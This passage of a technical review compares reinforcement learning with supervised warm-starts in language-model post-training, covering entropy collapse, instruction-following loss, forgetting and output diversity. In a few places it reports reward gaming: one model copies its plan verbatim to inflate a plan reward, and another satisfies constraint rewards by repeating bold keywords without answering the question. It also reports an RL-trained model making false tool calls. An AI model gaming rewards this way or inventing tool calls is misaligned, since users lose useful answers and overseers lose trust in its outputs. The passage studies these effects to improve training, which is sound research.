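| Qwen2.5-3B-Base | no | peaked at 1.0 at step 10 and 0.9 at step 120 | reached 0.55, then fell to 0.10 | volatility |

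Prior collapse means that the model's choices were already too narrow before it started learning to plan, with a split of about 99 to 1 between two tokens. Qian and colleagues print a response in which the instruction-tuned model writes a plan, leaves out the required reasoning, runs the same search twice, and names a singer who appears in none of the retrieved documents. The reward does little to enforce the missing steps, since a correct answer would have earned the full reward without them.

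Qian and colleagues blame instruction tuning for the low entropy. That is plausible, since the base model started at 0.5 after the same kind of preparation. However, the instruction-tuned model had also been through RL on refining, which could have lowered its entropy, and the paper doesn't report its entropy before that stage. The successful run ended at 0.1, so low entropy is a problem only if the model reaches it before learning the task.

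In the Qwen3 run, entropy rose until token choices were at least as random as an even pick among about 12 tokens. The model misplaced tags, its format became unreliable, and the reward disappeared. The volatile run swung between more and less random behavior. The response printed from that run starts with a good plan and search, then breaks its tags, repeats invalid actions, and ends with the answer "and". Qian and colleagues attribute this to the model not having learned to refine, since the same base model succeeded when it learned that skill first.

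They conclude that RL on planning needs enough initial entropy, stable training and the prerequisite skills. The stability requirement explains little, because it describes the outcome rather than something measurable beforehand. The evidence for each condition also comes from very few runs, and the paper reports no repeats of these four.

The difficulty of the protocol also matters. AutoRefine, an earlier method, uses RL without SFT to teach searching and refining but not planning. Averaged over seven question-answering benchmarks, it reached 39.6% accuracy with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 42.3% with Qwen3-4B-Base, so the two models that failed to learn planning could learn a simpler protocol without a warm-start. Of the twelve models in the comparison, only the base model Llama3.2-3B failed to train with AutoRefine, reaching 23.4%. Qian and colleagues attribute this failure to the model's poor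 instruction following.

In one experiment by Qian and colleagues, changing the reward was enough to make the model collapse, which undercuts their argument that the bottleneck is the starting model and not the reward. The plan reward normally gives full marks once the reasoning overlaps with the sub-question by more than 25%. When they made the reward keep rising with overlap instead, Qwen2.5-3B-Base learned to copy its plan word for word into its reasoning, and around step 90 the reward crashed from 0.6 to 0.1.

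### Warm-start examples from a small model

Qian and colleagues used the one model that had learned to plan to generate training examples for the others. This "seed model" was Qwen2.5-3B-Base after 200 steps of RL on refining and 200 on planning. It answered the training questions, and they kept the responses that had the right format and a correct answer. From these they chose 4,500, favouring varied searches and including questions that needed different numbers of steps. They trained each target model on these examples with three passes of SFT, followed by 200 steps of RL.

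After SFT, entropy at the start of RL was between 0.12 and 0.28 in all eight runs for which the paper reports it. For a choice between two tokens, this range corresponds to odds of roughly 97-to-3 to 92-to-8. SFT on the same examples can therefore raise a model's entropy when it is too low and lower it when it is too high, while also teaching the format and the refining step.

Qian and colleagues describe this range as suitable for stable RL, but their evidence doesn't establish its limits. The successful run without SFT started at 0.5, well above the range. All the models in the range had also learned the format, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of their entropy from the benefit of having learned the format.

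All twelve target models, both base and instruction-tuned, learned to plan and beat AutoRefine on average. The gain was 3.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 3.0 for Qwen3-4B-Base and 17.4 for Llama3.2-3B-Base. These gains combine the effects of planning and the warm-start. Qian and colleagues tested the warm-start more directly by also training Qwen2.5-7B-Base on planning and refining together without SFT. Most of the rollouts in that run were malformed and received no reward. Accuracy peaked at 40.5% around step 100, then fell to about 35%. With the warm-start, the model reached 46.1%.

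The warm-start worked almost as well with 1,500 examples as with all 4,500. Qwen2.5-3B-Base reached 42.3% after RL with the smaller set and 43.0% with the full set. SFT alone reached 37.9%, so RL still contributed substantially. The results tables omit the seed model itself, whose score would show how much the warm-start helped a base model that could already learn planning through RL.

### Why examples from a 72B model were less stable

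Qian and colleagues tested whether a larger model would be a better source of examples by replacing the seed model's responses with 4,500 correct ones from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The table gives average accuracy after RL.

| Target model | Examples from the 72B model | Examples from the seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base | 41.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 45.1% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 43.8% | 45.3% |

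The differences in accuracy look small, but they leave out much of the instability. RL with the 72B examples collapsed in multiple runs for the 7B and 4B models, and the table reports their best checkpoints before the collapse. Training with the seed model's examples remained stable.

Qian and colleagues think the 72B model reasoned in ways that the smaller models could imitate during SFT but not reproduce reliably. For example, a small model might learn how a complicated response begins without being able to finish it. During RL, it would then often fail partway through and get little useful reward.

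This explanation fits the results, but Qian and colleagues didn't measure the probability the target models assigned to each set of examples before SFT. The seed model's examples also worked for Llama models and 14B Qwen models, which presumably write differently from a 3B Qwen model. The difference in training between the seed model and the 72B model may matter more than the difference in size. The seed model had been trained on this protocol for 400 steps with nearly the same kind of task reward, while the paper mentions no such training for the 72B model. Comparing the target models' entropy after SFT on each set would also help, but the paper reports it only for the seed model's examples.

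### A search agent trained in the wrong order

The search agent in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) failed less visibly. Verma started RL before the model could write usable search queries. Every rollout failed the format check in the same way, so the reward stayed flat. After a short round of SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples, some rollouts passed and others failed, and RL could start to work with the same reward function.

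The search run failed because it lacked a training signal, as with the Llama model on GeneralPoints, not because entropy exploded. Verma had made the same mistake on a mathematics task, where the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. The book gives no log of the search run, so its account is useful as practical experience but is not a controlled comparison.

Verma advises using SFT for whatever it can teach, because it is cheaper and more stable than RL. A model needs a warm-start if it can't produce attempts that the scorer can grade. It can skip one if its attempts are already well formed and varied, with some right and some wrong. By this test, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct might still need SFT before learning to plan, because its attempts hardly varied, even though it could produce the rough format.

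According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), about half of the papers it covers skip the warm-start for simplicity. The others use one and report steadier early training and faster learning of the format. One of them, on the web-search agent WebSailor, compared the two approaches and found much higher final performance with a warm-start. The survey attributes the difference to rare early rewards and the many tool calls in each task. It also says the best size and length for a warm-start remain unknown.

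A warm-start doesn't remove the need to control entropy later. Verma's search agent became too predictable during RL, so Verma added a reward for entropy. A small bonus didn't stop entropy from falling, while a large one made the model so random that its output became incoherent. No fixed value worked throughout training, because the pressure towards lower entropy kept changing. The bonus caused the rise in randomness, so this result is not evidence about what happens without a warm-start.

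Raising the upper clipping limit only delayed the decline. The version that worked, Clip-Cov, also blocked updates on about 0.02% of tokens. It chose tokens that were already likely and had high advantages, because these lower entropy most under the covariance rule. Entropy then oscillated less and less before settling. Verma found that this version was the best of the five in the series, but its exact accuracy is uncertain because two evaluations with 500 questions per dataset gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. The book does not resolve the discrepancy.

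## Math problems with format constraints: which training loses more obedience

Reward, accuracy and entropy don't show whether a trained model still follows the instructions in its prompt. To measure this, *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) added format constraints to mathematics problems and compared RL-only training with SFT followed by RL. RL alone preserved more obedience in three of the four base models. When SFT came first, the SFT stage caused nearly all of the loss. The differences are small, though, and the models obeyed so few constraints before training that their obedience could not fall much.

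### Four base models on MathIF

The MathIF benchmark has 420 problems, ranging from grade-school exercises to competition questions. A third of the prompts have one constraint, a third have two and a third have three. The constraints include writing only in lowercase, avoiding commas, using a set number of bullet points and ending with a given phrase. A program checks each constraint, whether or not the answer is right.

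Fu and colleagues ran SFT on 18,000 correct solutions from the reasoning model QwQ-32B, each with at most 8,192 tokens of reasoning. For RL, they ran GRPO on about 40,000 ordinary mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. One version added 0.1 to the reward if the response included the markers that separate reasoning from the answer. The table gives the share of MathIF prompts on which each model met every constraint.

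| Base model | Before training | SFT | SFT, then RL | RL-only | RL-only with format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00% | 7.86% | 7.86% | 9.52% | 10.95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95% | 7.86% | 7.62% | 10.48% | 14.52% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28% | 7.86% | 7.14% | 8.33% | 7.62% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76% | 8.09% | 8.57% | 7.85% | 7.86% |

Adding RL after SFT changed the score by less than a point in every row. SFT followed by RL beat RL alone only for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and by just three prompts. RL alone met a larger share of individual constraints for all four models, by 0.8 to 6.2 points.

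The RL-only version of Qwen2.5-7B also improved less at mathematics. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 13.6% to 28.4%, compared with 32.8% for SFT followed by RL. It may have lost less obedience partly because training changed it less. That can't be the whole explanation, because the RL-only version of Qwen2.5-1.5B was better at both mathematics and following constraints.

### Sampling error and accidental compliance

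With 420 prompts, a score near 10% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap between RL alone and SFT followed by RL is 2.86 points, or 12 prompts. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of that gap is 2.0 points, and a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

The results probably aren't independent, since both models answered the same prompts. The gap would be significant at the usual 5% level if both models succeeded on at least 20 of the same prompts, but Fu and colleagues don't report the overlap. The losses relative to the untrained model are clearer, at 2.3 standard errors for RL alone and 3.8 for SFT followed by RL. These calculations don't account for variation between training runs, and Fu and colleagues report no repeat runs.

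The format reward raised the RL-only score of Qwen2.5-7B by four points, which is 1.8 standard errors, but didn't help the two Math models. It's not obvious why it would help, since MathIF doesn't test for reasoning markers. The run with this reward reached only 24.8% in mathematics, so here too a smaller change to the model could explain the result.

A bigger problem is that an ordinary solution can accidentally meet some constraints, such as a generous word limit or a ban on a particular word. Fu and colleagues also tested a released model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which met 19% of single constraints, 2% of pairs and 1% of triples. If it had an independent 19% chance of meeting each constraint, it would meet 4% of pairs and 1% of triples. The model scored 7.62% overall, about the same as the SFT models in the table, so those models may have lost nearly all the obedience that MathIF can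 detect. Applying the same checks to responses written without the constraints would show how much compliance is accidental.

### Response length

Fu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning makes models less obedient by putting too much text between the instruction and the answer. The models they examined obeyed less often when they reasoned for longer, but harder problems also lead to longer reasoning. Qwen3-32B met all constraints on 73% of the GSM8K prompts and 18% of the harder AIME prompts.

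Two other tests avoid this difficulty. In one, the researchers lengthened the reasoning on GSM8K problems by adding "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop. Compliance fell as the number of additions rose from two to eight. In the other, they ran RL on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with different limits on response length. DeepSeek had already trained this model by SFT on reasoning from R1, so these runs show the effect of RL after SFT.

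| Longest response allowed in RL | All constraints met | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| no further RL | 17.14% | 36.13% |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.05% | 28.73% |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.43% | 36.32% |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.91% | 40.03% |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.29% | 39.82% |

The trend is in the expected direction, although even the difference between the shortest and longest limits is only 1.9 standard errors.

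Repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's score from 43.8% to 59.3% but lowered its correct answers from 70.0% to 63.8%. The same change barely helped Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, which was trained with RL directly from a base model. The share of individual constraints it met rose from 32.3% to 33.1%, while its correct answers fell from 51.9% to 30.0%. The distance between the instruction and the answer is therefore unlikely to be the main reason this RL-only model disobeys.

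*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested how often six open reasoning models followed a constraint on either their reasoning or their final answer. They complied 15.6% of the time in their reasoning and 57.3% in their answers. Distance from the instruction also predicts the wrong result here, since the reasoning comes first and so is closer to the instruction. None of the models ever wrote its reasoning in JSON or capital letters when asked. A more likely cause is that their training contained few examples of reasoning in a requested format and seldom rewarded it. SFT on synthetic examples that followed such requests raised the compliance of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning from 11% to 27%.

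### Instructions that the reward ignores

A model rewarded for correct answers can drift away from a requested format, as in the two-format example. But most of the training problems in these experiments request no special format, so RL can reduce compliance on MathIF only if habits learned on ordinary problems carry over to problems with constraints.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, derive a formula for this kind of carry-over in a simplified model. They use it for solution strategies, but it can illustrate formats too. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy before training and $\pi_t$ the policy after $t$ units of training. With a single training prompt $x$, the probability of using approach $z$ on another prompt $x'$ becomes

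$$\pi_t(z\mid x')\ \propto\ \pi_0(z\mid x')\left[\frac{\pi_t(z\mid x)}{\pi_0(z\mid x)}\right]^{c},$$

where $c$ measures how much the model's internal features for the two prompts overlap. Suppose RL on plain problems raises the use of prose from 60% to 95% and lowers the use of bullet points from 40% to 5%. Another prompt explicitly asks for bullet points, and the model initially complies 80% of the time. With no overlap, compliance stays at 80%. With $c=0.5$ it falls to 53%, and with $c=1$ to 24%, even though training never penalised a response to that prompt.

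In their experiments, the loss in instruction-following varied by model. They ran GRPO on 48,000 math problems and, separately, SFT on 40,000 solutions from Qwen3-32B. The scores are percentages on IFEval, an instruction-following test.

| Starting model | Before training | RL-only | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT (instruction-tuned) | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |

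Both models started out far more obedient than Fu and colleagues' models. Under RL, the base model's obedience fell by more than two standard errors, while the instruction-tuned model's hardly changed. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the base model's RL data lowered its score further, to 56.7. Unreadable output may partly explain the collapse after SFT, since both SFT models also scored zero on two unrelated benchmarks. The study did not test SFT followed by RL.

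### Stable IFEval scores and false tool calls

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, also found little change in an instruction-tuned model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on tool-use tasks that required it to reason before acting. Its IFEval score fell from 62.4 to 59.8, about one standard error, and its score on ComplexBench, which combines several constraints in one request, fell from 60.8 to 59.4.

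Yet the model had become much more likely to make false tool calls when it lacked a suitable tool. Yin and colleagues wrote requests that each required one of 296 tools, then withheld that tool. When the prompt listed no tools at all, the share of responses with a false tool call rose from 34.8% to 90.2%. When the prompt listed only an irrelevant tool, it rose from 54.7% to 100%. The model's tool calls had come to depend less on which tools the prompt listed, and IFEval doesn't test that dependence.

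They attribute this mainly to reasoning. When they ran the same RL without the reasoning step, false tool calls rose only to 41.4% with no tools listed and 63.6% with an irrelevant one. But the model also learned less in that run, with an average reward of 0.28 compared with 0.45, so the two runs differ in how much tool use the model learned as well as in whether it reasoned. False tool calls also increased during GRPO on GSM8K, so the effect doesn't require training data about tools.

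### Why RL usually forgets less than SFT

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either RL or SFT and no KL penalty. At the same accuracy on the new task, the RL models kept nearly all their earlier performance on six other benchmarks, while the SFT models lost much of theirs. If skipping SFT were the main cause of lost obedience, the RL models should have lost more. However, only one of the six benchmarks, IFEval, tested instruction following, so a moderate loss there could be hard to see in the combined result.

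Their explanation is that a new task usually has many good solutions, and RL tends to find one close to the original policy because it reinforces the model's own successful responses. SFT instead moves the model towards the solutions in its training examples, however unusual they are for that model.

With a reward of 0 or 1, the always-right policy closest to the starting policy is the starting policy restricted to its right answers, as in Dymetman's analysis. If the starting policy is right with probability $P$, the KL divergence of the restricted policy from the starting one is $-\log P$, which is 0.63 for a model that was right 53% of the time and 4.6 for one that was right 1% of the time. Even training that changes a model as little as possible therefore has to change it more when the task is harder for it.

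Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient RL converges to the closest solution under certain conditions, including that some available policy is always right. The two-format example breaks this condition because its accuracies are fixed at 50% and 60%. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out drift towards the more accurate format. Real networks also don't fully satisfy the theorem's other assumptions.

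The experiments also link forgetting to how far fine-tuning shifts a model's outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to recognise clothing and handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. The fine-tuned network's KL divergence from the original on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothing. In the language models, the figure was 71%. When the researchers chose SFT labels that minimised the divergence, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL.

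To find out which part of RL matters, they compared four training methods on the science questions. Training only on the model's own correct responses worked about as well as GRPO, while training on other models' right and wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Chen, Razin and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *Retaining by Doing* (2025) with four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their runs, although the Llama models trained on IFEval were an exception. SFT also caused much less forgetting when they generated new examples from the current model at the start of each epoch.

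These studies don't compare RL alone with SFT followed by RL, but they suggest that the RL stage should stay fairly close to the SFT model and recover little of the obedience that SFT lost. Fu and colleagues saw this. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found much the same in 11 released models that developers had trained with RL after SFT on reasoning from R1. These models scored an average of 0.22 points lower on IFEval than the SFT models. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports somewhat better results. RL recovered some abilities that SFT had damaged, but it barely surpassed the best SFT checkpoint. During RL, IFEval stayed at 27% in one model and rose from 67% to 70% in the other.

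### What the SFT examples contain

The content of the SFT examples also matters. Tang and colleagues compared eight models, which developers had fine-tuned on mathematical reasoning, with the original models. On average, accuracy on MathIF rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the share of prompts with all constraints met fell from 50.1% to 21.3%. One fine-tuned model found the right polynomial remainder but called it $R$, although the prompt had forbidden capital letters. Mathematical solutions normally use capital letters, so a model that copies their style closely will break this rule.

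Broader examples can teach obedience too. Among the 23 released models that Fu and colleagues tested, the RL-only Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B met all constraints on 15.5% of prompts. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which started from the same base model and was trained with SFT but no RL, met them on 42.6%. This reverses the order in Fu and colleagues' own training experiment, possibly because DeepSeek's SFT data covered writing and factual questions as well as mathematics. The two models also differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

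But the lack of constraints in the examples can't be the only problem with SFT. Chen and colleagues ran SFT on correct responses that the starting model had written itself, and the model still forgot more than it did under RL. Differences in learning rate may contribute to the gap in some studies. Cheng, Huang and colleagues used a rate 50 times higher for SFT than for RL, but Shenfeld and colleagues tested overlapping ranges and still found that SFT forgot more. A useful next experiment would repeat the MathIF comparison from an instruction-tuned model, with one SFT run on solutions that obey varied constraints and another on ordinary solutions to the same problems.

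### RL that rewards the constraints

The most direct remedy is to reward obedience. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, ran GRPO on prompts with up to six constraints each and rewarded the model for each constraint its response met. The training constraints included those in IFEval, so they built a second test, IFBench, from 58 new ones, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions.

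| Starting model | IFEval before RL | IFEval after | IFBench before RL | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | – | 88.2 | – | 54.1 |
| Tülu 3 (instruction-tuned Llama 3.1) | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 base | – | 87.8 | – | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 base | – | 70.4 | – | 46.6 |
| OLMo 2 instruction-tuned | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |

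The base models had no SFT, yet they ended close to the instruction-tuned models on IFEval and ahead of them on IFBench. A model can therefore learn to follow format instructions without a warm-start, provided that the reward depends on following them. Only the base models used a template that made them reason before answering, which may explain their lead on IFBench.

Training on some constraints also helped with others. When Pyatkin and colleagues removed every constraint about formatting, or every one about upper and lower case, from the training data, the IFEval score barely changed. Removing those about length or keywords lowered it more. The range of numbers used in the training constraints also mattered. For example, models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits below 20 than models whose training had included those lower limits.

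The reward also produced a new kind of degenerate output. One prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices, and required several keywords, at least 972 words and six highlighted sections. The trained model printed the keywords in bold over and over and never addressed the question. Tülu's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of overall response quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. The trained Qwen2.5 base model scored 1.1 on the same test and 15.3% on GSM8K, so it had learned to satisfy constraints without becoming a useful assistant.

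To counter this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a second model that rated how well a response answered the prompt. A response that met constraints gained an extra point if this rating was high and lost half a point if it was low. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6 and IFEval stayed fairly high at 86.1, but IFBench reached only 30, so most of the gain on unfamiliar constraints disappeared.

Later work extends the rewards to instructions that a simple program can't check. *VerIF* (2025) and *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) use code to check requirements such as length and a language model to check requirements such as style. *VerIF*'s IFEval score was 84.5 with both checks, 76.2 without the code and 74.7 without the language model. *ImpRIF* (2026) runs SFT before GRPO and also rewards the reasoning process, with GPT-5 as the judge. Human annotators considered 90 of 100 sampled scores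 from the judge reasonable. Performance still declined as the number of constraints grew.

Long reasoning is harder to train this way. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) points out that when one local mistake breaks an instruction, the reward penalises the whole response, much as one bad step made the search agent's sensible plans less likely. The paper proposes training on small edits to the reasoning instead.

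## Cases in which the supervised stage does the harm

When SFT came before RL in the MathIF experiments, it caused nearly all the loss of obedience. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared Olmo 3 models after each stage of training and found that SFT removed up to 62% of the variety in their answers, while models trained with RL alone kept a median of 94%. In two other studies, RL alone led to better scores than SFT followed by RL. A warm-start is therefore not always necessary, and a bad one can do damage that RL doesn't repair. The damage depends on how long SFT runs, where its examples come from and what the starting model can already do.

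### Variety after each stage of training

Ai2, which develops Olmo, released checkpoints from three lines of training that share one 7B base model. The Think line started with SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO) and RL. The Instruct line had the same three stages, but its 2.2 million SFT examples came from more sources and left out the reasoning. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to RL, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or general tasks.

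Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, which ranged from arithmetic to story writing. A separate network converted each answer into a vector $e_i$ that represents its meaning. The diversity score is the average cosine distance between pairs of answers:

$$D=1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j),\qquad K=16.$$

Sixteen identical answers get a diversity score of 0, and eight copies each of two unrelated answers get 0.53. The base model averaged 0.32, the finished Think model 0.12 and the finished Instruct model 0.11. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity remained after each stage, averaged over the tasks.

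| Line | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | 93% |

The 38% loss after SFT in the Instruct line combines the effects of two rounds of SFT, because that line started from the Think model immediately after that model's own SFT. The first round cut diversity to 38% of the base model's level, and the second, on broader data, raised it to 62%.

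RL slightly increased the diversity of the Think model's answers, which was already low, but further reduced that of the Instruct model's answers. On GSM8K, the Instruct model's RL stage alone removed 37% of the base model's diversity.

Three other measures help to interpret the loss. The Vendi Score turns the same cosines into an effective number of different answers. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of cosines divided by $K$, the score is

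$$V=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big),$$

which is 1 for identical answers and 16 for completely unrelated ones. It fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished Think and Instruct models. A count of distinct word sequences gave the opposite impression on story writing. In the Think line it rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the cosine score fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the model was using more varied wording to tell more similar stories. The last measure uses a classifier to judge whether the answers imply or contradict one another, and it also showed less diversity on most tasks.

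Karouzos and colleagues then switched off the Think models' reasoning with an empty reasoning block. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 18%, but the answers did not become more varied. The narrowing was therefore not just a side effect of reasoning before answering.

### Varied answers and wrong answers

Some of the variety in the RL-Zero models' answers comes from mistakes. On GSM8K they answered between 50% and 61% of questions correctly on one attempt, about the same as the base model's 56%, while the Think model reached 93%. A model that gets half the questions wrong will give more varied answers than one that is nearly always right.

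Training can reduce diversity by removing errors or by narrowing the range of acceptable responses. To separate the two effects, Karouzos and colleagues recalculated diversity using only correct answers. On IFEval, 83% of the diversity loss remained, so most of it came from narrowing. About 60% remained in mathematics, 38% on the coding benchmark MBPP, and less than 10% on another coding benchmark, HumanEval, where most of the loss came from removing errors.

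A comparison at equal accuracy gives better evidence that the RL-only models kept useful diversity. The Think model with its reasoning switched off and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse. Taking the most common of 16 answers helps less when the samples repeat the same mistake. It raised accuracy by 15% for the RL-Zero model and 7% for the Think model.

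The RL-Zero models may have kept their variety partly because RL had changed them little. A judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. The prompts may also have failed to elicit what the models learned in RL. In Wang, Dravid and colleagues' experiments, an RL-only version of the same base model reached 75% on MATH-500, well above the algebra score here. Diversity also depended somewhat on the reward. The model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, and those rewarded for working code kept 88%.

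These results are compatible with the RL-only failures in other models. Unlike the Llama model playing GeneralPoints, Olmo's base model had successes for RL to reinforce from the start, because it could already solve more than half of the GSM8K questions. The RL-Zero models are finished releases, and developers seldom release a run that has collapsed. A high diversity score also does not rule out every kind of collapse. The search agent that broke down into fragments of words and symbols might have scored very well, because random fragments have little in common. The score also doesn't measure whether answers change when the instruction changes.

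### Two tasks on which RL alone did better

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained instruction-tuned models to predict their own behaviour. In the training task, the model sees a question and a proposed change to it, such as an added misleading remark, and estimates how likely the change is to alter its answer. The researchers trained the models on this task alone but tested them on nine kinds of question about themselves. A skill score of 0 means the predictions are no better than a fixed guess based on how the model usually behaves.

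| Training | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.007 | +0.108 |
| SFT | −0.069 | −0.019 |
| SFT, then RL | −0.110 | +0.104 |
| RL-only | +0.070 | +0.129 |

For Llama, RL after SFT made the average worse. For Qwen3, RL repaired nearly all the damage from SFT but still scored slightly below RL alone. The RL-only Llama score of +0.070 comes from the best checkpoint of a run with several passes through the data, while another RL-only run peaked at +0.037. Both are well above SFT followed by RL, although all the gains are small in absolute terms.

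Most of Llama's loss came from unfamiliar answer formats. Every SFT example had the same JSON layout, with the model's answers before and after the change and an estimated probability. Other tests required different outputs, such as a new edit to the question that would change the answer. Zeng and colleagues found that the SFT-trained models often produced gibberish on these tests, which scored zero. Two of the nine tests, writing an edit and recalling an earlier confidence rating, account for about three-quarters of Llama's net loss after SFT and RL. The tool-calling model similarly scored 0 in an unfamiliar format after SFT.

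The RL-only runs also practised a single format, and the reward included a bonus for it, yet they didn't lose the others. That agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that RL usually changes a model less than SFT does. A test restricted to the training task would have missed the difference. On held-out examples of that task, SFT was slightly better than RL at giving higher probabilities to changes that did alter the answer, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.73 compared with 0.70. (A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

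The second comparison is from Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (*VideoAuto-R1*, 2026). They trained the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct to answer questions about videos. The warm-start used the existing Video-R1-CoT dataset, which contains written reasoning as well as answers. RL used GRPO with rewards for correct answers and the required format. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Training | VideoMME | MVBench | VideoMMMU |
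|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 67.1 | 54.7 |
| SFT | 60.1 | 64.0 | 53.8 |
| SFT, then RL | 61.7 | 64.3 | 53.5 |
| RL-only | 66.1 | 71.2 | 56.4 |

SFT followed by RL gave worse results than no training on all three benchmarks. On two of them, RL also improved the SFT model less than it improved the original model. On MVBench, for example, it added 0.3 points to the SFT model and 4.1 to the original.

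Liu and colleagues blame low-quality reasoning in the SFT data. That is plausible, but they did not repeat the comparison with better examples. The choice of RL questions may also have favoured the run without SFT. The researchers kept only questions that the original model answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts. After SFT, the model would succeed and fail on different questions, so the same set might suit it less well.

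Reasoning examples may have been of little use on these tasks. When Liu and colleagues tested three existing video reasoning models, direct answers were about as accurate as reasoned ones on several benchmarks, and reasoning helped consistently only on VideoMMMU. However, in early experiments, training models to choose whether to reason often caused another form of mode collapse, in which they always reasoned or never did. The final version of VideoAuto-R1 avoids this choice during training by always giving an answer, then reasoning, then giving a second answer.

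### How long to run SFT

Developers often start RL from the SFT checkpoint with the highest score. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, tested this rule on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a base model for programming. After a short warm-up to teach the response format, they ran SFT on 5,000 problems with reasoning from Gemini 2.5 Flash. They saved checkpoints at intervals from 1 to 5.8 passes through the data, then ran 400 steps of GRPO from each, with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty.

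The table gives averages over three seeds. Pass@1 and pass@10 are the success rates within one and ten attempts. Entropy is measured at the first token of the response. The last column comes from a separate evaluation after RL, with 128 samples per problem instead of 20.

| Passes through the SFT data | Entropy before RL | Pass@1 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL | Pass@10 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
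| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 | 0.597 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 | 0.643 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 | 0.594 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 | 0.566 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 | 0.553 |

The longest SFT gave the best pass@1 before RL and the worst pass@10 in both later columns. But the fall from 0.806 to 0.481 shrinks to 0.597 to 0.553 in the larger evaluation, where the checkpoint with 1.9 passes did best. The difference between the evaluations is hard to explain, because taking more samples should make the estimate more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. In the larger evaluation, RL also reduced pass@10 for all five checkpoints, including the one with the least SFT, which started at 0.663.

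Aphale and Liu explain the failure by the loss of a training signal. At a success rate of $p$, a group of eight ties with probability $(1-p)^8+p^8$. Setting this to one-half gives the threshold below which most groups provide no signal. The second term is negligible for small $p$, so

$$p^*\approx 1-2^{-1/8}=0.083.$$

With 16 rollouts the threshold drops to 4.2%. Larger groups help, but doubling the group size only halves the success rate the model needs.

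This threshold can't explain why the collapse began. The checkpoint with 5.8 passes started at 0.187, further above the threshold than the others, and only about 19% of its groups would have tied. In one of the three runs that started from this amount of SFT, pass@1 fell to 0.085 by step 50 and 0.020 by step 200, when about 85% of groups would have tied. Ties alone wouldn't lower the score, and the model later partly recovered, with pass@10 rising from 0.176 to 0.331. These calculations also use the success rate on test problems, while the training signal depends on the success rate on training problems.

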